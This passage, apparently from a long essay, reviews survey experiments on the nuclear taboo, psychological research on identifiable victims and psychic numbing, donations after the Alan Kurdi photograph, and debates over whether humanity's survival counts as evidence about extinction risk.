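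Frightening material could even increase support for nuclear use. In an experiment in Israel that Doreen Horschig describes in Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, respondents whom she reminded of their own mortality were more likely to support a nuclear strike on a foreign country. Horschig thinks that people who feel threatened turn to whatever seems able to destroy the threat. Koch and Wells described foreigners dying, whereas Horschig made people think of their own deaths. A photograph from Hiroshima might lead viewers to picture the enemy's children and recoil from the weapon, or to picture their own and want to strike first.

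### Does it matter that the weapon is nuclear?

If nuclear weapons carry a stigma, people should be more reluctant to use them than other weapons, even when the number of deaths and the chance of success are the same. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested this with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. In their scenario, Japan is fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering a strike on a munitions factory.

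The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of options whose features vary at random. The options were strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory, each with one of six kinds of weapon. Each strike had a 95% or 65% chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each respondent judged ten pairs of strikes. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate separately how much each one mattered.

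The number of deaths mattered most, but people also had a clear order of preference among the weapons: cyber attacks, conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They chose nuclear strikes 32.7% of the time, compared with about half the time if the weapon had made no difference. When the nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than the alternative, 76% still chose the alternative.

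Press and colleagues found almost the reverse in 2013, when people were more willing to use nuclear weapons if the weapons worked better. Allison and colleagues suggest that Americans may tolerate nuclear use less when they have many other options, whereas earlier studies often gave them only one alternative. The risk of retaliation also differed, because China and Russia can answer a nuclear strike with one of their own and Libyan terrorists can't. Fear of retaliation could produce the same answers as a stigma against nuclear weapons.

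The vague wording of the death tolls is also a problem. Respondents told that "many" people would die may have imagined more deaths from a nuclear weapon than from a cyber attack. If so, some of their apparent dislike of the weapon is dislike of killing. The researchers avoided exact numbers partly because governments seldom know them beforehand and partly because precise tolls can numb people. These are sensible reasons, but the vagueness makes the result harder to interpret than the 11-point gap in the Iran study, where the tolls were identical.

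*The lesser evil?* (Smetana and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because they associate chemical weapons with "rogue" states. This ranking fits Price's history of the stigma on gas. In the 2023 experiment by Allison and colleagues, people were more averse to nuclear weapons than to chemical ones, but the difference was small compared with the gap between either of them and conventional weapons.

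### What people answer in polls and in scenarios

Ordinary polls give very different results from the scenarios. In January 2025 Battistelli and Farruggia polled 802 Italians. Eighty-one percent said that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that using them is always wrong, while only 10% said that they are just more powerful and sometimes appropriate. Italy has no nuclear weapons of its own, but it has not renounced them altogether, since it relies on American protection.

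In 2023, Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland used this kind of gap to criticise *Kettles of Hawks*, pointing to polls in France, Britain and the United States that show fairly strong opposition to nuclear use. Critics also object to the material respondents read. In the Libyan story, the headline of the mock newspaper article reports that the Joint Chiefs think a nuclear strike doubles the chance of success. A reader who trusts generals could take this as advice.

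Sagan and Valentino answer that these are realistic tests, because a taboo has to work in the situations where a government is tempted to break it. They also reject the complaint that the stories stir up too much emotion. They argue that a respondent at a computer feels far less than Americans did in 1945, after years of war, so the surveys probably understate how many people would support a strike. This is a good reply about anger and fear for the troops, but it works less well for pity, because a few lines about 100,000 deaths also stir far less of it than news from a burning city would.

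Battistelli and Farruggia think ordinary polls measure considered opinions about nuclear weapons in general, while scenarios measure more emotional attitudes to an immediate threat. I think it matters more what people must give up to oppose nuclear use. An Italian who tells a pollster that nuclear use is always wrong gives up nothing, while an American who refuses to bomb the Iranian city in the scenario has to accept the deaths of 20,000 soldiers. Similarly, many people who say that lying is always wrong would lie to save a life.

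But the survey scenarios exaggerate what is lost by not using nuclear weapons, because they remove most of the doubts that a president would have. The bomb ends the war as promised, and respondents don't have to live with the aftermath. In the Korean War, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs doubted that nuclear weapons would do much good.

The scenarios also start after officials have proposed a nuclear strike, a step that a strong taboo would prevent. A respondent who reads that the president is choosing between an invasion and a nuclear strike learns that respectable people have already proposed it. The surveys therefore measure how the public might react once its leaders treated the weapon as an ordinary option. They are strong evidence against the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, but weaker evidence about how likely anyone is to propose it.

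### From public opinion to decisions

The public's view of nuclear weapons can restrain a government only if officials care what the public thinks. Allison and colleagues cite three experiments that suggest they do. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that seeing opinion data changed high-level politicians' views on international issues. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. Smetana and others (2025) studied nuclear weapons directly and found that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support their use.

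These studies are valuable because their participants hold power or advise people who do, but the studies still measure only what officials say about a hypothetical decision. An American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress or the public, perhaps within minutes, and would learn what voters thought only afterwards. Public opinion would probably matter more in a long war such as Vietnam, where a president had months to think about protests and elections.

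Public opinion could also encourage officials to use nuclear weapons. The Iran study suggests that 60% of Americans might approve of a nuclear strike that saved 20,000 soldiers. In Koch and Wells's control group, two-thirds would have accepted the president's decision even though most preferred conventional bombs. Nixon said he had rejected nuclear weapons because of the uproar they would cause, and these figures suggest that a later president could expect less uproar, at least at first. The drop from 67% to 35% is the best available hint of how opinion might change once pictures of the victims began to arrive.

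The way advisers present the options could matter too. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, some respondents were first offered only a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million people, and later also one that would kill 100,000. The share who supported a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%. Some of that increase is to be expected, because a person can sensibly accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million. But respondents who saw the smaller strike first ended up with the same three options, and only 32.2% chose a nuclear strike. Seeing the deadlier strike first seems to have made the smaller one look moderate, and one respondent called it "kind of like a bargain".

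Eisenhower worried more about foreign opinion than domestic opinion. Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, doubts that foreign opinion is as hostile to nuclear use as policymakers assume. In three experiments in the United States and one in India, he varied which country carried out a nuclear strike. Respondents were as willing to approve of a strike by an ally or partner as one by their own government, and no more likely to call it immoral. They were harsher only when the attacker was a foreign country that was not an ally or partner. This casts doubt on the view that a country that used nuclear weapons would lose its friends. But Schwartz's respondents were judging strikes on other countries, while the allies who worried Eisenhower in 1953 expected to be bombed themselves.

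## Psychological experiments on single victims, mass death and memorable events

Explanations of why survivors' testimony might turn people against a nuclear strike rely on research into other subjects, mostly donations to charity, because no experiment has tested the testimony itself. According to this research, people give more to one named child than to millions of unnamed ones, their concern does not grow in proportion to the death toll, and they judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. Some of these findings have held up much better than others when different researchers repeated the experiments, though campaigners often present them as settled.

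### One hungry child or three million

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to help one named person more than a number of unnamed people. The best-known demonstration is in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five dollars each to fill in a survey, then gave each of them a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali at risk of starving. The other gave statistics, for example that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. On average, people gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

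Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about this inconsistency. Among them, donations for Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations after the statistics barely changed, at $1.26. In a separate experiment with 159 people, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38, the statistics alone $1.14, and both together $1.43. Adding the statistics removed about three-quarters of the extra money her story had raised. Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought weakens sympathy for one person without creating much for the other victims.

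If these findings are right, the humanitarian conferences of 2013 and 2014 may have weakened the survivors' stories by presenting them alongside estimates of two billion people at risk of famine.

But the two letters also differed in how much good a donation seemed likely to do. In Rokia's letter, the money would go to her and change her life for the better, whereas the other letter described a problem so large that five dollars could make no visible difference to it. Donors may care about that. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* models giving as a product of donors' mental images, their feelings and the impact they expect to have. Another problem for the sympathy explanation is that when Small and colleagues asked people how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, the answers did not differ significantly between the two letters.

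Later research has found only a very small effect. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave. That means identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent (0.05 squared) of the variation in helping. In one experiment with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004.

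Maximilian Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the same results, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and got an average of 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that their statistical method pulls estimates towards zero, so a result near zero does not prove that there is no effect. The objection is reasonable for the reanalysis but does not apply to new experiments. Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia study. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records the attempt as a failure, with identifying the victim explaining at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. However, their participants only imagined giving money, while those in the original study gave real money.

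Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, used real money in two experiments with 3,671 people. Each participant could take 60 pence and leave 10 for a poor child, or take 50 and give the child 50. In the first experiment, the researchers had already drawn the child at random for some participants and would draw one later for the others. The generous option was chosen by 93% of the first group and 92% of the second. In the second experiment, some participants saw the child's name, age and photograph, and again the identified children received no more. Because more than nine in ten people in the first experiment were generous even when the child had not yet been drawn, identification could hardly have increased giving there, so that result is weaker than the sample size suggests.

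Other studies have also found little effect from the number of victims shown. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) adapted materials from earlier experiments and found no difference between appeals that showed one victim and appeals that showed many. Its measures included support for government spending on emergency aid, which is closer to politics than a donation is. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam that lists the identifiable victim effect among the claims that did not hold up. A technique called "unit asking", in which fundraisers first ask donors what they would do for one person and then how many people they want to help, did better.

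A name and a face therefore seem to add less than many people assume, though testimony may still be useful. Koch and Wells gave Americans a written description that nearly halved approval of a president's nuclear strike, and it included no survivor's story or photograph. The details of what happens to people may thus matter more than who they are.

Vu and colleagues also found that many participants chose not to learn how their decision would affect the child, which may matter more for photographs of victims. Some participants could see what each option paid them, but had to press a button, at no cost, to learn what it paid the child. More than half did not press it, and the share who chose the generous option fell to about 60%, whether or not the researchers had already chosen the child. Apparently, some people who behave well when they know the consequences prefer not to know them. They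 can avoid a museum more easily than a picture on the front page of their newspaper.

### Numbing in Hiroshima and at a distance

The term psychic numbing comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors in Hiroshima in 1962. In *Death in Life* (1968), he described people who had walked past the dead and dying, fully aware of what they saw, and had quickly stopped feeling anything about it. He thought this kept the horror from overwhelming them, and he called it psychic numbing when it lasted.

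The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on both the Rokia experiments and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, applies the term "psychic numbing" to people far from a disaster. Lifton had used it for survivors who had seen more than they could bear. The people Slovic studies have usually seen only a death toll, and in his account each further death adds less to their concern than the one before.

A simple formula illustrates this. Suppose that concern grows as the square root of the number of deaths:

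*concern = k × √deaths*

Here k is a constant that depends on the person. If the number of deaths doubles from 100,000 to 200,000, concern grows by a factor of √2, an increase of about 41%. The first death adds k to concern, and the hundred-thousand-and-first adds only about k/632. On the same assumption, the high estimate of deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 210,000, would cause only 38% more concern than the low estimate of 110,000. The square root is not a measured law, and other curves that rise but gradually flatten would show the same pattern.

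*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* includes a test of this idea that varies the deaths of American soldiers instead of foreign civilians. In one version of the Iran story, a nuclear strike reduced expected American deaths from 8,000 to zero. In another, it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes saved 8,000 soldiers, but if k is 1, the square-root formula gives a reduction in concern of about 89 in the first version (√8,000) and only 32 in the second (√20,000 − √12,000). Support was higher when the strike reduced deaths to zero, as the researchers predicted. Numbing is not the only possible explanation, because a strike after which 12,000 soldiers still die is also much less successful.

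Other tests have given contradictory results, which evidently depend a great deal on how researchers ask the question. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000, as though the same lives counted for less in a larger disaster. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the original experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both attempts at one experiment confirmed this numbing, but all three attempts at the other found a preference for saving the smaller proportion.

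Slovic and others also make the stronger claim that concern can fall as the number of victims rises. Under the square-root formula, by contrast, 200,000 deaths always cause more concern than 100,000. In one experiment, people could donate to one needy child or to two, with a photograph, name and age for each. They felt less good about giving to two, and those whose feelings dropped tended to give less. In 2005 the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported that people offered more to save one identified sick child than a group of eight.

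When other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison with 1,835 Americans, participants offered about three of a hypothetical five dollars, whether the money was for one child or eight. Many offered the full amount, so the five-dollar limit may have hidden a difference. Participants offered less when the children were Russian than when they were American, which matters for any weapon whose victims are likely to be foreigners.

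The evidence that compassion declines is therefore weak. But people gave as much for one child as for eight, so they took almost no notice of how many lives were at stake. If people respond to deaths from a bomb in the same way, Hersey lost little by writing about six people in Hiroshima instead of 100,000, and campaigners can't expect a weapon a hundred times as destructive to cause anything close to a hundred times the alarm.

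### Floods and famous names

Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who introduced the idea, tested it in *Availability* (1973) by playing people recorded lists of names. Each list contained 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. They remembered the famous names more easily and took this as a sign that there had been more of them.

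A recent disaster is also easy to remember, and people take precautions after one. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher studied flood insurance across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then fell back to its earlier level over roughly the next nine years. It also rose, by about a third as much, in towns that had not flooded but received the same television stations as those that had. Households there had mostly seen the flood on the news, so the increase is good evidence that images of a disaster elsewhere can make people act. It does not prove that they were irrational, because a nearby flood also gives them new information about the risk.

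Availability makes an event seem more likely, which is different from making it seem shameful. A person who can easily picture a nuclear attack may join a campaign against the weapons, but may equally build a shelter or vote for more missiles. After Hiroshima, Soviet leaders hurried to build their own bomb.

Restraint in using nuclear weapons also makes nuclear war harder to imagine. Floods recur and remind people to buy insurance, but each year without a nuclear attack leaves fewer people who remember one. Films and other invented examples may help to replace those memories, but the availability heuristic gives no reason to think their effect would last longer than that of real events.

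### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Kurdish boy from Syria, drowned when his family tried to cross from Turkey to the Greek island of Kos. A photograph showed him lying face down on a Turkish beach. According to The Conversation's *How much power can one image actually have?*, it reached 20 million people through Twitter within hours, and millions more saw it on front pages the next day. By then, the war in Syria had killed an estimated 250,000 people, and human rights groups had been publishing the rising total for years with little visible effect on the public.

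Slovic and his colleagues were able to measure part of the reaction because the Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month earlier and kept daily records.

| Period | Average donations per day (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 |
| Second week after | 404,626 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 |

Donations in the first week were about 55 times as high as in the week before, a figure that *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* also quotes. By the second week they had fallen by almost four-fifths. In the sixth week they no longer differed significantly from the level before the photograph, although many refugees were still arriving in Sweden. Internet searches for "Syria" and "refugees" followed a similar course but stayed somewhat above the August level.

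These figures are more persuasive than most laboratory results because thousands of people gave their own money without knowing that anyone would study them. But there was no comparison group that had not seen the photograph. Germany opened its border to refugees stranded in Hungary in the same week, and charities and newspapers were appealing for money. The photograph probably also caused much of the news coverage, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the stories and appeals. It also showed a small child, and an adult might have attracted less sympathy.

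Later images and deaths did not bring the attention back for long. About a year later, a photograph of a dazed and bloodied Syrian boy in an ambulance also spread worldwide, but both reactions were short-lived, according to The Conversation. In May 2016 some 700 refugees drowned in the Mediterranean, and *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* notes that their deaths received considerably less coverage. The contrast fits the idea that one victim moves people more than hundreds do, but it also fits the simpler explanation that drowned refugees were no longer news by then.

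Sympathy did not shape policy for long either. In late November 2015, less than three months after the photograph, the Swedish government announced much stricter asylum rules because it could not cope with the number of arrivals.

### When a worse option is on the table

People find numbers easier to judge when they can compare them. *The Compassion Fade Effect* (Meier, 2025) summarises laboratory research in which donors gave more to smaller groups when they saw a single request, but preferred larger groups when they could compare several. Comparison therefore seems to reduce the numbing, but it may have a dangerous side effect in decisions about nuclear weapons.

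*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (*Texas National Security Review*, June 2026) warns that a nuclear strike can start to seem acceptable when people compare it with a more destructive one. Among the people who first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million Iranians, 169 who had preferred to continue the ground war switched to the smaller strike once it was available.

The results from people who saw the smaller strike first support the warning less well. Adding the larger strike should have made the smaller one look better by comparison, but support for the smaller strike fell from 31.6% to 28.2%, and 4% chose the larger one. Across both groups, 59 people who had first chosen a nuclear strike turned against it after seeing the two death tolls side by side.

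An adviser who opens with the most destructive plan may therefore win approval for a smaller one, while adding a horrifying plan at the end seems to have little effect. Support for the smaller strike was about 46 percentage points higher among respondents who said it mattered to them that 100,000 deaths were better than 2 million. But they gave this reason after choosing, so it may partly be a justification.

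Strong feelings can also increase support for a nuclear strike. The researchers asked about eight attitudes that they regard as punitive, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. People who endorsed at least five were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as people who endorsed one or none. About 65% of those who supported a strike considered their choice virtuous, compared with 70% of those who chose to continue the ground war. Identifying wrongdoers can strengthen such feelings. Small and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones. In a war, the public would probably see the faces of enemy leaders as well as those of the victims.

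### Making the effect last

These experiments measure momentary responses, such as a five-dollar donation or a rating on a seven-point scale. None tests whether a rule against using a weapon can restrain leaders decades later, when they may never have seen the photographs and have strong reasons to break the rule. The Kurdi donations suggest that feeling alone would not last nearly long enough.

The Swedish records contain one exception to the decline. The number of people who signed up to give every month rose from 106 in August 2015 to 1,061 in September, and hardly any of them had cancelled by January. Monthly donors need to feel moved only once, because their payments continue until they cancel.

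Canada had a similar arrangement for refugees, a private sponsorship programme dating from the late 1970s. It lets groups of citizens bring refugees to the country if they promise to support them, usually for a year. The photograph appeared during a federal election campaign, which gave parties a reason to make promises about refugees. *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* credits the reaction with leading to the resettlement of some 40,000 Syrians over the next two years. It cites a survey in which 83% of private sponsors said Kurdi's death had influenced them "very" or "somewhat". Because the survey covered only sponsors, it cannot show how often people who were upset by his death went on to sponsor refugees. But those who did had to keep supporting them after the photograph had left the news.

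In both countries the arrangement existed before the photograph, much as the Geneva Protocol and a draft treaty existed before the pictures from Halabja. The 1963 test ban also had a lasting effect, because it stayed in force after strontium levels in children's milk fell and parents had less reason to worry.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* proposes such rules for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Every list of options for a president should include real non-nuclear ones. Advisers should be required to argue against a strike and be given time to do it, and no single person should be able to order one. Simulations and personal stories should make the harm vivid to the people deciding. The article argues that memories of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped to restrain American leaders in Korea and Vietnam, and that this protection has since faded. Government records only partly support the first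 claim, because the officials quoted in them talked much more about allies, escalation and world opinion than about the victims of 1945.

The survey did not test any of these procedures, and the Rokia experiments give some reason to doubt that more time to think would make a president more humane. Careful thought made people less generous to Rokia and no more generous to anyone else. But Small and colleagues suggest that thought might have the opposite effect when the victims are foreigners for whom people feel little sympathy at first, as civilians in an enemy city usually would be. The case for shared authority depends less on psychology, because even a president who had never seen a photograph of Hiroshima would need a second person's consent.

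## Catastrophes that would leave no survivors to testify

Yoshito Matsushige was far enough from the explosion at Hiroshima to survive and take photographs, and people in undamaged cities could later see them in a magazine. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to take photographs or see them, so people would have to decide to prevent it without having seen one like it.

### No witnesses and no second try

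In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) quotes survivors of Hiroshima at length, because he thinks only they give a glimpse of what the figures for blast and heat mean for people. But he writes that their testimony "illumines only a tiny corner" of a full nuclear war and cannot describe extinction at all. He found less to say about larger attacks, since fewer people would be left to suffer. Scientists can't make up for the missing testimony with experiments either, because they have no second earth to test.

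Schell separates extinction from killing by imagining a substance that sterilises everyone and does no other harm. No one's life would be shortened, but the species would die out. The example also shows a limit of the argument, because this extinction would take most of a century and have billions of witnesses, some of whom might find a cure. People can't learn from a disaster that is too fast or too permanent to correct, and a lack of witnesses is only part of the reason.

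The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both problems. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) defines it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In the second case there could be survivors, but they could never recover what they had lost. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work against such risks. Engineers can study a plane crash and make the next plane safer, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

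This matters more if extinction would be an accident, because people normally find their mistakes by trial and error. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the American writer on AI risk Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) writes that if someone destroys the earth, it will probably be by mistake, since even greedy or reckless people need a world to carry out their plans in.

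In the 1950s the German philosopher Günther Anders described a growing gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. He wrote in 1956 that we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot sufficiently mourn them (quoted in Dawsey 2026). *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* calls this the Promethean gap, and it resembles what psychologists later called psychic numbing. In a text excerpted on the website Aphelis, Anders wrote that the people in charge of the weapons were also "unable to conceive what we can construct".

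Schell disagreed, and thought the difficulty came from the nature of extinction rather than from any weakness of the mind. A vivid enough description could narrow the gap if Anders was right, but on Schell's view even someone with a perfect imagination could picture only the events before the last death.

Both men still wanted people to try. Anders told his readers to "have the courage to be afraid" and to frighten their neighbours too, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024). But fear does not always make people more careful. When Doreen Horschig reminded Israelis of their own deaths, they became more willing to support a nuclear strike.

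### Does survival count as evidence?

People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without dying out, which seems to be a reason to think the risk is low. A simple example shows how strong a reason it is. Suppose someone considers two hypotheses equally likely at first. On one, the risk of extinction is 1% in each decade, and on the other it is 20%. The chance of surviving five decades is then 0.99⁵, or 0.951, on the first hypothesis and 0.8⁵, or 0.328, on the second. By Bayes's rule, the usual way of updating beliefs on evidence, the probability of the low-risk hypothesis after five decades is

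*0.951 / (0.951 + 0.328) = 0.74*

Survival has raised the probability of the lower-risk hypothesis from 50% to 74%. This lowers the estimated risk for the next decade, averaged over the two hypotheses, from 10.5% to about 5.9%.

According to the selection argument, survival should not count in this way. Anyone who looks back after five decades will find that humanity survived them, whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because if it had not, nobody would be alive to look back. The observation was certain under both hypotheses, so it cannot favour either. The probabilities stay at 50% each, and the estimated risk stays at 10.5%.

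Ćirković and colleagues make this argument mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. They call the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". In their example, there is a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. There is then a 5% chance of an eruption that humanity survives and a 50% chance of no eruption. People remain in 55% of the possible histories, and only one in 11 of those includes an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their records.

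The deadlier a catastrophe is, the more survivors will underestimate its probability if they judge by their own history. For events that would certainly kill everyone, "Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" concludes that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators could not set off a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the earth. Cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator could produce have struck the earth and the moon for about 4.5 billion years, and both are still here. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, because if the earth had been destroyed, we would not be here to observe it.

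### Thomas's reply

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that survival is evidence of low risk after all, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. Whether they could have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself.

The selection argument gets much of its appeal from a comparison with fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so she can't infer from her catch how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas agrees that she can't, but only because the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small ones. Our existence is more like the second net, because people are more likely to exist if the risk is low.

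Thomas also imagines a Martian named Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. In the example of the five decades, Jill could have seen humanity die out but sees it survive, and nobody would object if she raised her probability for the low-risk hypothesis to 74%. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about both planets. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which isn't evidence about the risk on Earth, so Jack should also reach 74%.

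The factor of 5.5 is calculated correctly, but Thomas thinks it is the wrong figure for Jack's problem. Jack has the records and wants to estimate the chance of an eruption, while the factor is for someone who already knows the true chance and wants to predict what the records will probably show. Suppose the records cover 11 periods and show one eruption, and that humanity again has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The table compares two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period.

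| | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| The records show one eruption, if humanity survives | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Survival would have been very unlikely if eruptions were common. The evidence in both rows together is about 72 times as probable if the chance is 1 in 11, the frequency in the records, as it is if they are common. Someone who takes survival for granted looks only at the second row and concludes that eruptions are probably common. Thomas calls ignoring the first row a form of base-rate neglect, as when a doctor looks at a test result and forgets how rare the disease is.

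The two sides therefore disagree about whether to treat survival as something that might not have happened or as given from the start. Thomas admits that the answer depends partly on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose you know that you are a person but not which one. You have a 1 in 10 chance of being Jack in a world of 10 people, and a 1 in 100 chance in a world of 100. Learning that you are Jack is then evidence for the smaller world. Extinction means fewer people, so this reasoning pushes estimates of the risk back up. Thomas rejects it because it would make the odds of an ordinary coin toss depend on how many people the result would later bring into existence. In any case, the same reasoning would affect Jill's estimate as much as Jack's, so the fact that Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption can't be what makes his estimate wrong.

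The dispute continues. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still thinks survival may have led people to underestimate natural catastrophes, and adds that some may be overdue and easy for humans to trigger. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) study life elsewhere in the universe using all the evidence an observer has, while allowing that this evidence could have been different, which is close to Thomas's approach.

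Thomas has the better argument, since it is hard to see why Jack and Jill should disagree about the same planet. But survival is weak evidence when the record is short. Surviving five decades can help distinguish a risk of 1% per decade from one of 20%. If the two possibilities are 1% and 2%, it raises the probability of the lower figure only from 50% to 51%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. That is a poor assumption for nuclear weapons, because arsenals grow and shrink, and a worse one for AI, which changes every few months.

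### Near misses

Near misses leave people alive to report them, and they are more common than catastrophes. Schell mentions three early-stage alerts of American nuclear forces in about two years. A faulty computer chip caused two of them, and the third began when someone mistakenly loaded a test tape of a missile attack. He also repeats a report that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

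Near misses show particular ways a disaster could start, and engineers can fix some of them, for instance by replacing a faulty chip. They are much less useful for estimating the overall risk, because nobody knows how close each one came to disaster. If each of the 13 near misses on Chatham House's list had a 1% chance of ending in a nuclear explosion, the chance of at least one explosion was about 12% (1 − 0.99¹³). If each had a 10% chance, it was about 75%. The list is consistent with either figure, so readers can take it as proof that the safeguards work or that they keep almost failing. A nuclear explosion would not by itself cause extinction, so estimating that risk also requires estimating how far a war would spread and what it would do to the survivors.

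### When a small disaster is a guide to a large one

We can learn most about a larger disaster from a smaller one when both would harm people in the same way and we know how the harm grows with size. By Schell's figures, heat from the Hiroshima bomb could ignite newspapers a little over two miles away, and heat from a 20-megaton bomb could ignite them 25 miles away. The larger bomb would cause the same kind of burns, so what Hiroshima's doctors learned about them still applies.

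Hiroshima is a poor guide to nuclear war in other ways. The city had little local fallout, so it did not experience the mass radiation sickness that a bomb exploding on the ground could cause over a wide area. Many of the injured walked out of the city before the fires merged, which would be much harder after a bomb that started fires nine miles out. Help also came from places the bomb had not touched. Schell points out that a full-scale nuclear war would devastate those places too, and that no help could come from outside the earth.

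It is therefore useful to ask whether the things that let people survive the small disaster would still be there in the large one. The same question applies to any AI accident that people might take as a warning shot. If engineers could stop a faulty system by switching it off, people can learn little from the accident about a system that engineers could not switch off.

Some effects also appear only above a certain scale, or go unnoticed for years. People could not learn from one bomb over Hiroshima what thousands of bombs would do to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists had been testing nuclear weapons for more than a decade before they recognised, around 1960, that electromagnetic pulses from the explosions were causing the electrical failures around the test sites.

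Surviving a disaster is still some evidence that people can survive others like it. Ćirković and colleagues accept this in a more general version of their model, where a record of many past disasters makes it less likely that such disasters are usually fatal. If every possible chance of extinction from one kind of disaster seems equally likely at first, and humanity survives four of them, the chance of surviving a fifth is five in six. This holds only if the fifth resembles the others, so surviving four floods is not evidence that humanity would survive an asteroid.

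People easily forget that every disaster in the historical record is one that somebody survived. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that people thought worth preparing for. A country that has rebuilt after every war may likewise expect to rebuild after a nuclear one. People can correct such a mistake after a larger flood, but nobody would be left to correct it after an extinction.

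Evidence from beyond human history can help researchers estimate natural risks. Astronomers can observe exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed the observers. Smaller craters also give some idea of how often large asteroids strike, although Ćirković and colleagues warn that it isn't clear where to begin the extrapolation.

For dangers that people create, there is no such outside record, so researchers have to use models to extrapolate from the small cases to the large one. In 1975 the American National Academy of Sciences estimated that a large nuclear war would destroy 30% to 70% of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere. Schell thought ozone loss was probably the most important worldwide effect. A year after his book came out, scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cause famine. A model's estimates of the effects it includes can therefore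 be uncertain, and it can also leave out the worst effect.

Schell argued that this uncertainty should not delay action. Because the stake is "humanly speaking, infinite", he wrote, even a small chance of extinction is morally the same as a certainty, and "we have no right to gamble". This is a persuasive argument against waiting for proof, but it gives little help in choosing between policies. Someone who thinks deterrence prevents a world war could say that disarmament also carries a small chance of extinction. If any chance counts as a certainty, both policies are equally forbidden, and a government would still have to ask which makes extinction less likely.

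## Films, scenarios and models of disasters that have not happened

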